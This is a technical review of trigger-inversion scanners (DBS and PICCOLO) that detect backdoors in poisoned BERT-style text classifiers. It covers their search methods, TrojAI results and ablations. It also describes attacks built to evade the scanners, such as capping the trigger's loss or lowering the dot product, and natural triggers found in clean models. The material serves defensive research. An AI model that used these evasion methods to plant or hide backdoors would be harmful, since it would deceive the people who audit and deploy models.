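PICCOLO is designed for a search that ends on a blend of words, so it uses the blend only to rank candidates and judges the model with separate tests. Dynamic bound-scaling (DBS), which Shen and colleagues presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2022, is designed to make the search itself end on real tokens. It starts from a softmax mixture of the whole vocabulary and lowers the temperature in stages, which concentrates the weight at each position on one token. If the inversion loss gets too high, DBS raises the temperature again and adds random noise. It accepts a result only if it is almost one-hot and has a low loss.

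### What the temperature does to the weights

As in the softmax searches described earlier, every token has a score in each position of the trigger, and DBS uses the same temperature $T$ for every position. The table gives the weights of three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The last column gives the first token's weight if another 30,519 tokens with a score of 0 are added, which makes the vocabulary as large as BERT's.

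| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token | First token, full vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.0002 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0.09 |
| 0.125 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | almost 0 | 0.996 |

Halving the temperature has the same effect as squaring every weight and rescaling the squares to sum to 1. The squares of the three weights at a temperature of 1 are about 0.44, 0.06 and 0.01, and dividing each by their total gives the row for 0.5. This never changes the ranking of the tokens, as *PISG* (2026) points out in work on a different search problem. Lowering the temperature therefore only extends the lead of the token that already has the largest weight, so the gradient steps between temperature changes have to put the right token in the lead.

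The last column shows how abrupt the change can be in a large vocabulary. At 0.25 the leading token has 9% of the weight, and the model receives something close to the average of all the embeddings. After one more halving, it receives almost exactly the leading token's embedding, so the loss before the halving may be a poor guide to the loss after it.

### The search step by step

Shen and colleagues write the method as a constrained problem:

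$$\min\;T\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{inv}}<\beta'.$$

The bound $\beta'$ controls the search, while the threshold $\beta$ decides afterwards whether to report a backdoor. For each supposed target label, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Insert the mixtures into the clean sentences and adjust the scores by gradient descent to lower $L_{\text{inv}}$.
2. Every $s$ epochs, compare the loss with $\beta'$.
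3. If the loss is below $\beta'$, divide $T$ by 2.
4. Otherwise, multiply $T$ by 5, up to a maximum of 2, and add a separate random number to every score.
5. If the largest weight in every position is 1 and the loss is below $\beta'$, save the result as the best trigger so far.
6. Continue until the epochs run out.

A softmax weight only approaches 1, so step 5 must allow some tolerance in practice.

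Suppose the search meets the bound at temperatures of 1 and 0.5 but fails at 0.25. The temperature then rises to 1.25, and the top weight in the three-token table falls from 0.98 to 0.61, before any noise is added. A second failure in a row would raise the temperature to 6.25, but the cap limits it to 2. If the search succeeds instead, the temperature halves to 0.625, then 0.3125, and so on.

One failed check undoes more than two successful ones, so the search can reach a low temperature only if it meets the bound fairly consistently. Away from the cap, the temperature falls in the long run only if the share $p$ of successful checks satisfies $p\ln 2>(1-p)\ln 5$, which requires $p$ to be above about 70%.

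Raising the temperature also makes it easier for the other tokens to regain weight, because the gradient for a token's score is proportional to its weight divided by the temperature. For the third token in the table, raising the temperature from 0.25 to 1.25 makes this factor about 74 times as large, though Adam offsets part of the difference.

Shen and colleagues draw the noise from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 0 and a spread of 10. If 10 is the standard deviation, the first token in the table stays ahead of the second in only about 53% of draws. Among 30,522 tokens, the largest random number in a position is typically about 40, so even a token with a substantial lead would often lose it. If 10 is the variance, the largest is about 13. Shen and colleagues describe backtracking in DBS as more moderate than restarting the whole search after a failure, as other methods do. With noise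 this large, the difference may be slight, at least for the choice of token.

The search uses ten positions, 200 epochs and an initial learning rate of 0.5. The paper does not give values for $s$ or $\beta'$, so reproducing the results requires the published code. The value of $s$ matters because it limits how often the search can change its temperature. If $s$ were 10, 200 epochs would allow only 20 checks.

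Two settings appear only in the appendix. For sentiment models, DBS also uses a clean model from the TrojAI collection to steer the search towards neutral words, much as PICCOLO does with its optional fourth term. For models that label names in text, which have more classes, DBS runs 20 epochs on each pair of victim and target labels, then continues with the two most promising pairs.

Shen and colleagues use ten positions even for longer triggers because they found that a subset of the trigger's tokens can have a high attack success rate. That does not hold for attacks like SOS, which require every token. If the trigger is a single token, the other nine positions must still settle on tokens before the search accepts the result, so the returned text will contain more than the trigger.

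### Optimal zones and false zones

Shen and colleagues explain why a search that starts from a meaningless blend of tokens ends at the trigger by describing the loss as a landscape. The trigger lies in an "optimal zone", a region where the loss is about as low as it is at the trigger. At a high temperature, the landscape is smooth and this zone is large, so gradient descent can easily reach some part of it. As the temperature falls, the zone shrinks around the trigger, and the search moves closer to the trigger.

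A "false zone" is a low-loss region around some other solution that does not contain the trigger. If a search enters one and the temperature only keeps falling, the search will end on the wrong token. Starting at a low temperature does not work either, because the loss landscape is then full of steep peaks, and most of the places where the search can settle are single tokens with a high loss.

In Shen and colleagues' illustration, the search first enters a false zone whose loss is as low as the trigger's. The loss meets the bound, so the search lowers the temperature, and the loss stays low. But at the lowest temperature it reaches a single token with a high loss. The search backs up and tries again from a nearby point, but reaches another bad token. It then returns to the highest temperature, where the noise happens to move it into the optimal zone, and from there it descends to the trigger.

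The paper's description and its algorithm differ on what happens when the search fails to meet the bound. In the description, the search first tries noise alone, and only if that fails does it raise the temperature, back to the most recent value at which it met the bound. The algorithm adds noise and multiplies the temperature by 5 in the same step, which can raise it past that value. For example, a search that succeeded at 0.5 and failed at 0.25 goes to 1.25 instead of back to 0.5.

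A defender can recognise a bad solution by its loss. Poisoning trains the model to give the target label a probability close to 1 whenever the trigger is present, so the trigger's loss should be close to 0. If the search settles on tokens with a loss of 2, the defender can discard them without knowing what the trigger is. In most optimisation problems, the value of the global minimum is unknown, so there is no such way to tell it from a local one.

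This test becomes useful only as the temperature falls, because a meaningless blend of tokens can easily pass it at a high temperature. Near a one-hot vector, the model receives nearly the same input as it would from real text, so the loss is nearly the same too. The rise in loss as the temperature falls reveals the relaxation gap, and DBS responds by searching again instead of reporting a token that does not work.

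Passing the test doesn't prove that the tokens are the trigger, because other text may have a low loss too. In a clean model, the search should keep failing until the epochs run out. The published pseudocode doesn't specify what to return in that case, although the detection rule needs a loss for clean models too.

### An attack on the low-loss test

An attacker could try to defeat this test by giving the trigger a moderate loss. Shen and colleagues simulated this by replacing the trigger's part of the training loss with $\max(\ell-\phi,0)$. Training then stops improving the response to the trigger once the loss $\ell$ falls to $\phi$, which corresponds to a target probability of $e^{-\phi}$. They trained ten backdoored models for each value of $\phi$ and mixed them with ten clean ones. These are the results for sentiment models:

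| $\phi$ | Target probability at which training stops | Detection accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.991 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.959 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.853 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.531 |

Detection gets worse, but the backdoor also becomes less reliable. The result in the last row is expected, because a probability of 0.37 does not flip a sentence's label in a model with two labels. The pattern was similar for models that label names and models that answer questions about a passage, where accuracy fell to 0.55 and 0.60 and the ASR fell below 0.45.

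Shen and colleagues conclude that an attacker will find it difficult to combine a high ASR with a moderate loss, but the row for 0.5 leaves some room for doubt. A trigger that gave every sentence a target probability of 0.61 would have a loss of about 0.5 and an ASR of 100%. The attack fell short of this, probably because training left too little margin and the target probability for some new sentences fell below 0.5. An attacker who held the probability near 0.7 on all inputs might do better, but this experiment did not test that.

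### Is the trigger the best solution at every temperature?

Shen and colleagues base the temperature schedule on the claim that the true trigger is a global optimum at every temperature. Poisoning justifies only the weaker claim that the trigger's loss is very low. If the trigger has a loss of 0.002, some mixture could still have a loss of 0.001. There is no clear reason why the mixture with the lowest loss in a backdoored model should be the trigger, and the paper does not compare the two losses.

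The words "at every temperature" add nothing to the claim, because scaling the scores and the temperature by the same factor leaves the weights unchanged. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 at a temperature of 1 give the same weights as scores of 0.5, 0.25 and 0 at 0.25. Every positive temperature therefore allows the same mixtures with the same losses, so a mixture that beats the trigger at a temperature of 2 also beats it at 0.1.

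This is also a problem for the constrained formulation. For any mixture with a loss below $\beta'$, even one that corresponds to no text, the temperature $T$ can approach 0 without changing the mixture if the scores shrink in proportion. Minimising $T$ alone therefore does not force the weights onto single tokens, so the algorithm needs a separate check for one-hot weights.

The algorithm still favours single tokens, because it keeps the scores where they are when it lowers the temperature. Write $L_T(w)$ for the loss as a function of the scores at temperature $T$. Then

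$$L_T(w)=L_1(w/T).$$

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25 compresses the loss landscape to a quarter of its width without changing its height, so the hills are four times as close together and the slopes four times as steep. This fits the rugged surface that Shen and colleagues plotted.

As the temperature falls, the optimal zone shrinks where it consists of blends, but the region in which the trigger itself has almost all the weight grows. So do the regions for all the tokens that have no effect on the model. This is because blends take up less of the score space at lower temperatures, and single tokens take up more. With two tokens, for example, neither has more than 90% of the weight only if their scores are within 4.4 of each other at a temperature of 2, or within 0.55 at a temperature of 0.25.

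Lowering the temperature also makes each gradient step change the token weights more. At first, Adam moves a score by up to about 0.5 per step at any temperature. If one token's score rises by 0.5 and another's falls by 0.5, the ratio of their weights changes by a factor of $e^{1/T}$, which is 1.6 at a temperature of 2, 2.7 at 1 and 55 at 0.25. At a low temperature, the search can hardly keep two tokens in balance, because a single step may give nearly all the weight to one of them. This is probably part of how DBS removes blends. If so, its success depends on the learning rate, and a much smaller rate might let blends survive at temperatures where they now disappear.

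Research on training ordinary classifiers supports this reading, although those classifiers apply the softmax to the labels rather than the vocabulary. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) finds that the actual learning rate is inversely proportional to the temperature. In *Temperature check*, Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues (2020) find that the temperature strongly affects how well a classifier generalises, and attribute this to the course of training rather than the model's confidence.

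*LUT-NN* (2023) is a closer parallel. It presents a method for running neural networks with less computation, using a softmax to approximate a choice among a few stored vectors. It describes the same tradeoff, in which a low temperature makes the choice nearly one-hot but also makes the gradients vary more, so training is harder. Earlier methods usually kept the temperature fixed or annealed it, meaning they lowered it steadily. Li and colleagues call DBS "annealing-like". The main difference is that its temperature depends on the loss and can go back up.

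Steadily lowering the temperature would not always produce a single token. In the earlier three-token example, where an equal blend of two harmless tokens has a low loss, halving the temperature leaves both weights at exactly one half. Noise or an uneven gradient step has to make the weights unequal before lowering the temperature can have any effect.

### Loss curves and ablation

Shen and colleagues also ran DBS on the backdoored question-answering model where ASCC's loss had fallen and then risen, and UAT's had fluctuated. Like ASCC, DBS quickly descended into a false zone, but it then backtracked out and eventually reached the trigger with a low loss.

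ASCC's entropy penalty and the temperature both favour concentrated weights, but the penalty changes what the search minimises, so the search may produce more concentrated weights with a higher inversion loss. Changing the temperature does not change the loss of any given mixture, and DBS can compare that loss directly with $\beta'$. In a second comparison, on one backdoored and one clean sentiment model, only DBS ended with clearly different losses for the two.

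These curves come from three models. Shen and colleagues also ran an ablation study on 120 models, 20 backdoored and 20 clean for each of three tasks, in which they removed either the temperature reduction or the backtracking. They report precision, the share of flagged models that are backdoored, and recall, the share of backdoored models that the scanner flags. The table converts both into numbers of models.

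| Version | Task | Precision | Recall | Clean models flagged (of 20) | Backdoored models missed (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DBS | Sentiment | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0 | 1 |
| | Names | 0.947 | 0.900 | 1 | 2 |
| | Questions | 1.000 | 0.850 | 0 | 3 |
| No temperature reduction | Sentiment | 0.559 | 0.950 | 15 | 1 |
| | Names | 0.581 | 0.900 | 13 | 2 |
| | Questions | 0.563 | 0.900 | 14 | 2 |
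| No backtracking | Sentiment | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0 | 4 |
| | Names | 0.936 | 0.750 | 1 | 5 |
| | Questions | 1.000 | 0.700 | 0 | 6 |

Without temperature reduction, the scanner flagged 42 of the 60 clean models, compared with 1 for the full method. These false alarms came from spurious triggers that were blends of tokens. The scanner also flagged 55 of the 60 backdoored models, so it did little to distinguish them from clean ones. Its overall accuracy was between 0.60 and 0.625, compared with 0.5 for flagging every model.

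The comparison probably overstates how much a defender needs temperature reduction in particular. Shen and colleagues attribute the false alarms to this version staying in the continuous space, so it seems to classify models by the loss of a blend of tokens. Recomputing the loss after projection should remove many of the false alarms, but the ablation did not test this.

Removing the backtracking did not change the number of false alarms, but the scanner missed three more backdoored models in each task. Without backtracking, the temperature keeps falling after the search has entered a false zone, and the search gets stuck on tokens that don't activate the backdoor. Three models out of 20 is a small difference for any one task, but chance is a less likely explanation because the difference appeared in all three tasks. The ablation also doesn't separate the effect of the higher temperature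 from that of the noise, since the algorithm always applies them together.

The published paper has the same algorithm, settings and ablation results as the preprint in which Shen and colleagues first described the method. Both versions label two of the three ablation columns "QA", and the first is presumably sentiment analysis. The published version adds a fifth comparison method, a discussion of restarts and the reason for using ten positions. It also explains that the scanner tries every trigger configuration in a TrojAI round, such as each combination of position and target label, and reports a backdoor if any of them gives a high ASR. This makes the scanner less likely to miss an unusual trigger but more likely to flag a clean model by mistake.

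The ablation counts, like PICCOLO's detection figures, don't show whether the inverted trigger is the attacker's. Li and colleagues object that Shen and colleagues never demonstrate that DBS recovers true triggers. The nearest thing to a demonstration is a single case, the question-answering model in the loss comparison.

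## How well did these methods detect backdoors in BERT-era classifiers?

In results published in 2022, PICCOLO and dynamic bound-scaling (DBS) each correctly classified about nine in ten TrojAI models as backdoored or clean. PICCOLO detected nearly all the models with single-character triggers but missed about a third of those with phrase triggers in round 5. The same research group built both scanners and ran these tests. Other researchers later tried the scanners on less conventional backdoors and had much less success.

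### The TrojAI text rounds

Rounds 5 to 8 of TrojAI, all from 2021, covered three tasks.

| Round | Task | Training models | Test models | Triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Sentiment | 1,648 | 504 | Characters, words, meaningful phrases and sentences |
| 6 | Sentiment | 48 | 480 | Characters, words, strings of random words |
| 7 | Labelling names | 192 | 384 | Characters, words, phrases |
| 8 | Answering questions | 120 | 360 | Characters, words, short phrases |

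The models use seven transformer architectures, including BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. About half are backdoored, so a scanner that gave the same answer for every model would have an accuracy of about 0.5.

In round 7, a model labels each name in a text as a person, a place or another category. The trigger makes the model mislabel names from one category as another, either throughout the text or only next to the trigger. In round 8, a model receives a question and a passage and marks the answer in the passage. Some round 8 triggers work only when they appear in the question.

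The round 5 training and test models share many triggers, according to Liu and colleagues. A contestant could train a detector to recognise the triggers in the training models and then use it to find the same ones in the test models. Such a detector would not help against an attacker who chose a new trigger.

TrojAI asked each detector for the probability that a model was backdoored and ranked entries by cross-entropy, where lower is better. A detector that always answered 0.5 would score 0.693, and the programme's goal was half of that. In round 5, PICCOLO scored 0.325 on the test set, even with help from a trained classifier, while the best rival entry scored 0.252. PICCOLO led the next two rounds, scoring 0.255 to the best rival's 0.362 in round 6 and 0.297 to 0.330 in round 7.

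### PICCOLO against GBDA and T-Miner

Liu and colleagues compared PICCOLO with their adaptation of GBDA and with T-Miner. For each suspect model, T-Miner trains a text generator to make small changes to random word sequences until the classifier gives them the suspected target label. It then tests the words that the generator adds most often. The table combines the architectures in each set and gives the share of models that each scanner classified correctly.

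| Models | Number | PICCOLO | GBDA | T-Miner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 5 training | 1,498 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Round 5 test | 469 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Round 6 training | 48 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Round 6 test | 480 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Older recurrent networks | 103 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

T-Miner was too slow to run on the whole test set, so its scores there come from random samples of 100 models per architecture. It took 47 to 56 minutes per transformer model, while PICCOLO and GBDA each took about five to nine minutes.

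The last row covers the kind of model used in T-Miner's own tests. PICCOLO leads GBDA there by one model out of 103, so its advantage appears only on transformers.

T-Miner's errors on transformers were mostly missed backdoors. In the round 5 training set, it detected 105 of 828 backdoored models and flagged 26 of 670 clean ones. GBDA made both kinds of error in the round 6 test set, where it missed 75 of 240 backdoored models and flagged 70 of 240 clean ones. On the same set, PICCOLO missed 27 backdoored models and flagged 18 clean ones.

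Liu and colleagues could not easily adapt either of the other two methods to named entity recognition, so they had no baseline for PICCOLO's round 7 results. On the test set, PICCOLO detected 159 of 192 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 6 of 192 clean ones, for an accuracy of 0.90.

### Which triggers PICCOLO missed

PICCOLO's detection rate depends heavily on the type of trigger. The next table counts only backdoored models, so false alarms do not affect it.

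| Trigger | PICCOLO, round 5 | GBDA, round 5 | PICCOLO, round 6 | GBDA, round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Word | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Phrase or sentence | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Several triggers in one model | 0.93 | 0.71 | – | – |

Models with a single phrase or sentence trigger made up 22% of the backdoored models in round 5 but accounted for 76 of the 140 that PICCOLO missed. The phrases in round 6 were random strings of words, and PICCOLO detected them more often than the meaningful ones in round 5. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the length and complexity of the round 5 phrases. They consider round 5 the hardest of the three rounds they entered, if a detector doesn't exploit the shared triggers.

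PICCOLO missed most of the 19 models whose trigger was a 31-word sentence beginning "An Outside Context Problem was the sort of thing most civilisations encountered". One or two words from such a long trigger may flip few predictions. The sentence also contains few words that express an opinion, so most of its words are probably missing from PICCOLO's dictionary.

Models with several triggers were easier to detect, because the scanner needs to find only one trigger. The trigger's position made less difference. In round 5, PICCOLO detected 78% of the triggers that worked only in the first half of a text, 82% of those that worked only in the second half, and 84% of those that worked anywhere.

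### DBS against ASCC, UAT and genetic search

Shen and colleagues tested DBS on rounds 6 to 8. They compared it with UAT, ASCC and a genetic search, which uses no gradients. Like ASCC, the genetic search originally chose from short synonym lists, but they extended it to the whole vocabulary. It keeps 300 candidate triggers, changes and recombines the better ones, and repeats this for ten generations. Each cell gives the accuracy on the test set and the average time per model.

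| Task | DBS | ASCC | UAT | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (round 6) | 0.954, 202 s | 0.766, 209 s | 0.854, 251 s | 0.798, 1,736 s |
| Names (round 7) | 0.916, 599 s | 0.686, 640 s | 0.897, 718 s | 0.638, 3,720 s |
| Questions (round 8) | 0.905, 532 s | 0.695, 563 s | 0.783, 613 s | 0.667, 4,310 s |

T-Miner was run only on a sample of the sentiment models, where its accuracy was 0.520. The genetic search was also run on samples, so its scores are less certain than the others.

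DBS clearly outperformed UAT on sentiment and question answering, correctly classifying about 48 more of the 480 sentiment models and about 44 more of the 360 question-answering models. On names, the difference was only about 7 models out of 360, which could easily be chance. UAT also ran with one candidate token per step, which probably weakened it, so a better-tuned version might have matched DBS on this task.

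UAT was the strongest alternative to DBS on all three tasks, though it uses no relaxation. ASCC, which searches the same convex hull as DBS, did worse than UAT on every task and worse than the genetic search on sentiment. The relaxation alone therefore can't explain DBS's success. The ablation study described earlier suggests that much of that success comes from raising and lowering the temperature.

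### Is DBS better than PICCOLO?

The two scanners have one test set in common, the 480 sentiment models of round 6. DBS classified about 458 of them correctly and PICCOLO 435. The higher count may not show that DBS is the better scanner, because Shen and colleagues did not run PICCOLO themselves and the two experiments differ in several ways.

Shen and colleagues fitted the decision threshold for DBS to labelled models from the same round as the test models, whereas Liu and colleagues give one pair of thresholds for PICCOLO. Even in round 7, the accuracies of 0.916 and 0.90 come from slightly different sets, because Shen and colleagues used 360 test models instead of 384. DBS has no published result for round 5, where PICCOLO did worst, and PICCOLO has none for round 8.

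*CLIBE*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, ran both DBS and PICCOLO on the same models, but these models had unusual triggers with no fixed wording. It reports that DBS took 206 seconds to scan a two-label BERT model and PICCOLO took 350. However, two of its times for PICCOLO, 350 and 537 seconds, also appear in the timings that Liu and colleagues published, so they may not be new measurements.

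### How the threshold affects the score

Shen and colleagues set $\beta$, the loss below which DBS reports a backdoor, separately for each task, using a quarter of the labelled training models (12 for sentiment, 45 for names and 30 for question answering). Twelve models are few for setting a threshold, but the test-set accuracy of 0.954 suggests that the sentiment threshold worked well for other models from the same round.

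The right threshold depends on the attack. Shen and colleagues also tested DBS on three attacks from outside TrojAI, using 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each.

| Attack | What activates the backdoor | $\beta$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Killer | A sentence structure | 0.3 | 0.950 |
| Combination Lock | A pattern of word substitutions | 0.3 | 1.000 |
| SOS | Several words that must all be present | 1.0 | 0.875 |

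If every clean sentence had the same probability of receiving the target label, that probability would be 0.74 at a loss of 0.3 and 0.37 at a loss of 1.0. The second is too low to flip the label in a two-label model. With the higher threshold, DBS can therefore report a backdoor even when the trigger it recovers fails on many sentences.

Shen and colleagues seem to have chosen these thresholds after seeing the losses of the same models they then classified. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect must choose one threshold in advance. At 0.3, DBS would probably miss more of the SOS models, and at 1.0 it could raise more false alarms in the other two tests. The published accuracies do not show how well DBS would perform with a single threshold.

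PICCOLO's threshold of 0.9 on the attack success rate (ASR) is easier to apply to a new model because its meaning does not depend on how the defender trained a detector. However, PICCOLO must use the dot product test to detect triggers with a lower ASR.

### Tests by other researchers

*CLIBE* acknowledges that both scanners perform very well on fixed words and phrases, and examines what happens when the trigger has no fixed wording. Its own detector makes a small change to the model's weights instead of searching for a trigger. The change is chosen so that a few texts receive the target label, and the detector then checks whether it has the same effect on other texts.

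The models in the table are BERT classifiers that sort news articles into four topics, and each backdoor affects articles from only one topic. There are 48 backdoored models for each type of trigger and 40 clean models. The table shows the percentage of backdoored models that each method detected, with false alarms on at most 10% of the clean models.

| Trigger | PICCOLO | DBS | *CLIBE* |
|---|---|---|---|
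| Machine-written continuation of the text | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Writing style | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Sentence structure | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

PICCOLO did little better than chance on backdoors triggered by writing style. It detected 6 of the 48 backdoored models and flagged 4 of the 40 clean ones. These results somewhat overstate how well PICCOLO and DBS perform, because *CLIBE* chose the thresholds that gave them the best scores on the test models.

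The sentence-structure result differs sharply from PICCOLO's earlier success. The trigger in that row comes from Hidden Killer. In Liu and colleagues' tests, PICCOLO detected all 20 BERT news classifiers with a Hidden Killer backdoor and flagged none of the 20 clean ones. The restriction to one topic may explain part of the gap.

Another likely reason is that *CLIBE* scored PICCOLO only by the ASR of the recovered words, which apparently leaves out the dot product test. In PICCOLO's own ablation, removing that test more than tripled the number of missed backdoors. The choice of clean sentences also matters, and *CLIBE* estimates that a random sample has less than a 5% chance of letting a recovered word reach an ASR of 0.8.

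Both scanners also work poorly when the attacker poisons a general language model before anyone adapts it to a task. Wei and colleagues ran PICCOLO 20 times on each of several such models, and it barely converged. Shen and colleagues had suggested training a classifier on top of the poisoned model and scanning the classifier with DBS, but they did not test this.

### Attackers who know the scanner

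Liu and colleagues also trained models to evade PICCOLO, either by pushing the trigger words down its ranking or by keeping the dot product low. The results for characters and words followed the same pattern as those for phrases, which are in the earlier sections. The table compares the weakest and strongest versions of each attack, with ten models per version.

| Attack | Trigger | ASR | Models detected (of 10) |
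|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the ranking | Character | 0.87 → 0.63 | 10 → 6 |
| Lower the ranking | Word | 0.86 → 0.67 | 10 → 8 |
| Lower the dot product | Character | 0.87 → 0.46 | 10 → 7 |
| Lower the dot product | Word | 0.83 → 0.62 | 10 → 9 |

Detection and ASR fall together in every row. DBS showed the same pattern when attackers kept the trigger's loss from getting very low. Under a moderate version of this attack, DBS had an accuracy of 0.85 and the trigger had an ASR of 0.81 for models that label names. For question answering, the figures were 0.80 and 0.79.

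Planting several triggers that act on different parts of the CLS embedding did not help the attacker much. PICCOLO still detected at least 88% of the models with two, four or eight triggers, and the strongest versions of the attack made the classifiers noticeably less accurate on clean text.

Whether an attack with a low ASR has failed depends on the attacker's aim, though Liu and colleagues regard such an attack as a failure. A trigger with an ASR of 0.63 has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts, which may be enough to get one spam message past a filter. Reese and colleagues make a similar point about attackers who can present a trigger many times.

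They therefore tested whether weak backdoors are harder to detect. They used question-answering models that NIST had trained for a 2023 round but excluded because the triggers were too weak. Most of these triggers scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on a measure of how closely the model's answer matched the attacker's, below the required 0.75.

Reese and colleagues ran every detector that contestants had submitted by March 2024 on these models. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one. The median fall in AUC was less than 0.05, which is reassuring. But the entries included methods other than trigger inversion, so we can't tell from this result how well inversion handles weak triggers.

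All these attacks are designed to hide a trigger from a particular scanner, but Reese and colleagues also describe how an attacker can alter training to weaken gradient-based inversion in general.

### Removing a backdoor with the recovered trigger

A defender can use the recovered trigger to train the backdoor out of a model. Write $\hat t$ for the recovered trigger and $\hat y$ for its target label. Shen and colleagues describe the aim as minimising

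$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D'}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)-\ell(f_\theta(x\oplus\hat t),\hat y)\big].$$

The first term keeps the model accurate on clean text, and the second pushes it away from the target label when the recovered trigger is present. The second loss has no upper limit, so minimising the expression as written could damage the model. In practice, the researchers inserted the recovered trigger into 20% of the retraining texts and labelled those texts correctly.

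They did this for 20 backdoored models per task.

| Task | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.980 | 0.051 | 0.909 | 0.892 |
| Names | 0.957 | 0.032 | 0.978 | 0.959 |
| Questions | 0.998 | 0.091 | 0.727 | 0.720 |

After retraining, the sentiment models misclassified about 11% of clean texts, so an attack success rate of 0.051 is no higher than their ordinary error rate. Clean accuracy fell by at most two percentage points.

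These results suggest that the recovered triggers had something in common with the real ones, even if the wording differed. They are not conclusive, because training on clean text can also weaken a backdoor, and Shen and colleagues do not report results for the same models given the same extra training without the recovered trigger.

The method also needs more data than the scan. Shen and colleagues used 10% of the original training data, but a defender who downloads a model may have only 20 sentences per class. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved, since a defender can't be certain that the whole backdoor is gone.

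### The verdict of the TrojAI programme

In the programme's final report (January 2026), Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially as models grew larger. It achieved acceptable scores in more than half of the rounds. The report lists results for two teams in each of the four text rounds covered here. The Purdue team built PICCOLO and DBS, and its scores for rounds 5 to 7 match those published for PICCOLO.

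| Round | Purdue AUC | Purdue cross-entropy | Indiana AUC | Indiana cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

Purdue's results were steady across the three tasks. Indiana's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.79 between the two sentiment rounds, possibly because the shared triggers had helped in round 5. Round 6 also had far fewer training models, which could explain the fall equally well.

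Indiana's round 6 entry also shows why the contest used two measures. Its AUC of 0.79 means it usually ranked backdoored models above clean ones. But its cross-entropy was worse than the 0.693 it would have scored by answering 0.5 every time, so some of its predictions must have been confident and wrong.

Reese and colleagues also write that trigger inversion assumes a small, consistent trigger, needs a lot of computation and careful tuning, and can fail when a trigger resembles ordinary data. They add that it can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same label, although PICCOLO did well on the round 5 models with more than one trigger. False alarms persisted throughout the programme, partly because clean models can have weaknesses that look like backdoors.

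The teams also spent much of their effort tuning detectors to each round. Reese and colleagues found that many detectors still worked well when the architecture or data set changed, but were very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate and the number of epochs. Consistent with this, PICCOLO failed on models that Yan and colleagues had stopped training early. TrojAI's organisers included only models with strong backdoors in the official sets, whereas a real attacker can stop training once the trigger works well enough.

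## Why do clean models also yield triggers?

A trigger search on a clean model can reach a low loss through a mixture of embeddings that matches no text, or through real words that flip the model's predictions. The mixture loses its effect when it is projected onto real tokens, so a defender can detect it by recomputing the loss on those tokens. Real words pass this check. For example, if inserting "tomatoes" makes a clean classifier call good film reviews negative, the relaxation gap is zero and the test on real text confirms the result. Such a word is a natural trigger, meaning that it sends many inputs to one label although nobody planted it. Closing the relaxation gap does not stop the search from finding natural triggers, and a better search may find more of them.

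### Natural triggers in downloaded models

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* describes a search for natural triggers in 14 text classifiers from a public collection. Five label long film reviews from IMDB, five label single sentences from Rotten Tomatoes reviews, and four sort news articles into four topics. The researchers used PICCOLO and dynamic bound-scaling (DBS) as attack tools, with 40 or 80 clean samples per search, and measured the attack success rate (ASR) on the whole test set.

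| Models | Search | Trigger length | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, one ALBERT model | PICCOLO | 1 word | 85% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, three models | PICCOLO | 4 words | over 94% |
| News topics, four models | PICCOLO | 2–6 words | over 90% |
| Film reviews, ten models | DBS | 10 tokens | over 80% |
| News topics, four models | DBS | 10 tokens | over 92% |

All 14 models therefore had at least one natural trigger of ten tokens or fewer. *Hardening Modern Pre-trained NLP Models Against Backdoors* (Shen, Liu et al.) gives further examples from clean models, including one trained on Yelp business reviews. The table combines examples from both papers.

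| Natural trigger | Training data | Change in prediction |
|---|---|---|
| tomatoes | Film reviews | Positive to negative |
| compelling refreshing refreshing | Film reviews | Negative to positive |
| torpedoes cyber filmmaking | IMDB | Positive to negative |
| refreshing | Rotten Tomatoes | Negative to positive |
| giving four because | Yelp | Negative to positive |

Some of these are easy to explain. "Refreshing" is praise, and a classifier that has learned the task should respond to it, though not so strongly that it ignores the rest of the review. "Giving four because" sounds like the start of a four-star review, and the Yelp data set labels four-star reviews as positive. "Tomatoes" expresses no opinion, yet it flipped about 90% of the test reviews. Perhaps the training data contained the word mostly in complaints, such as "rotten tomatoes", but the paper does not test this.

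*Backdoor Vulnerabilities* tests the general explanation on image classifiers. The researchers built triggers that worked on three models and tried them on others with different architectures but the same training data. Most kept an ASR above 70%. Changing the batch size, optimiser or number of epochs weakened the triggers somewhat but did not remove them. The researchers conclude that natural triggers come mainly from the data set. This seems likely for text too, although they did not repeat the experiment there.

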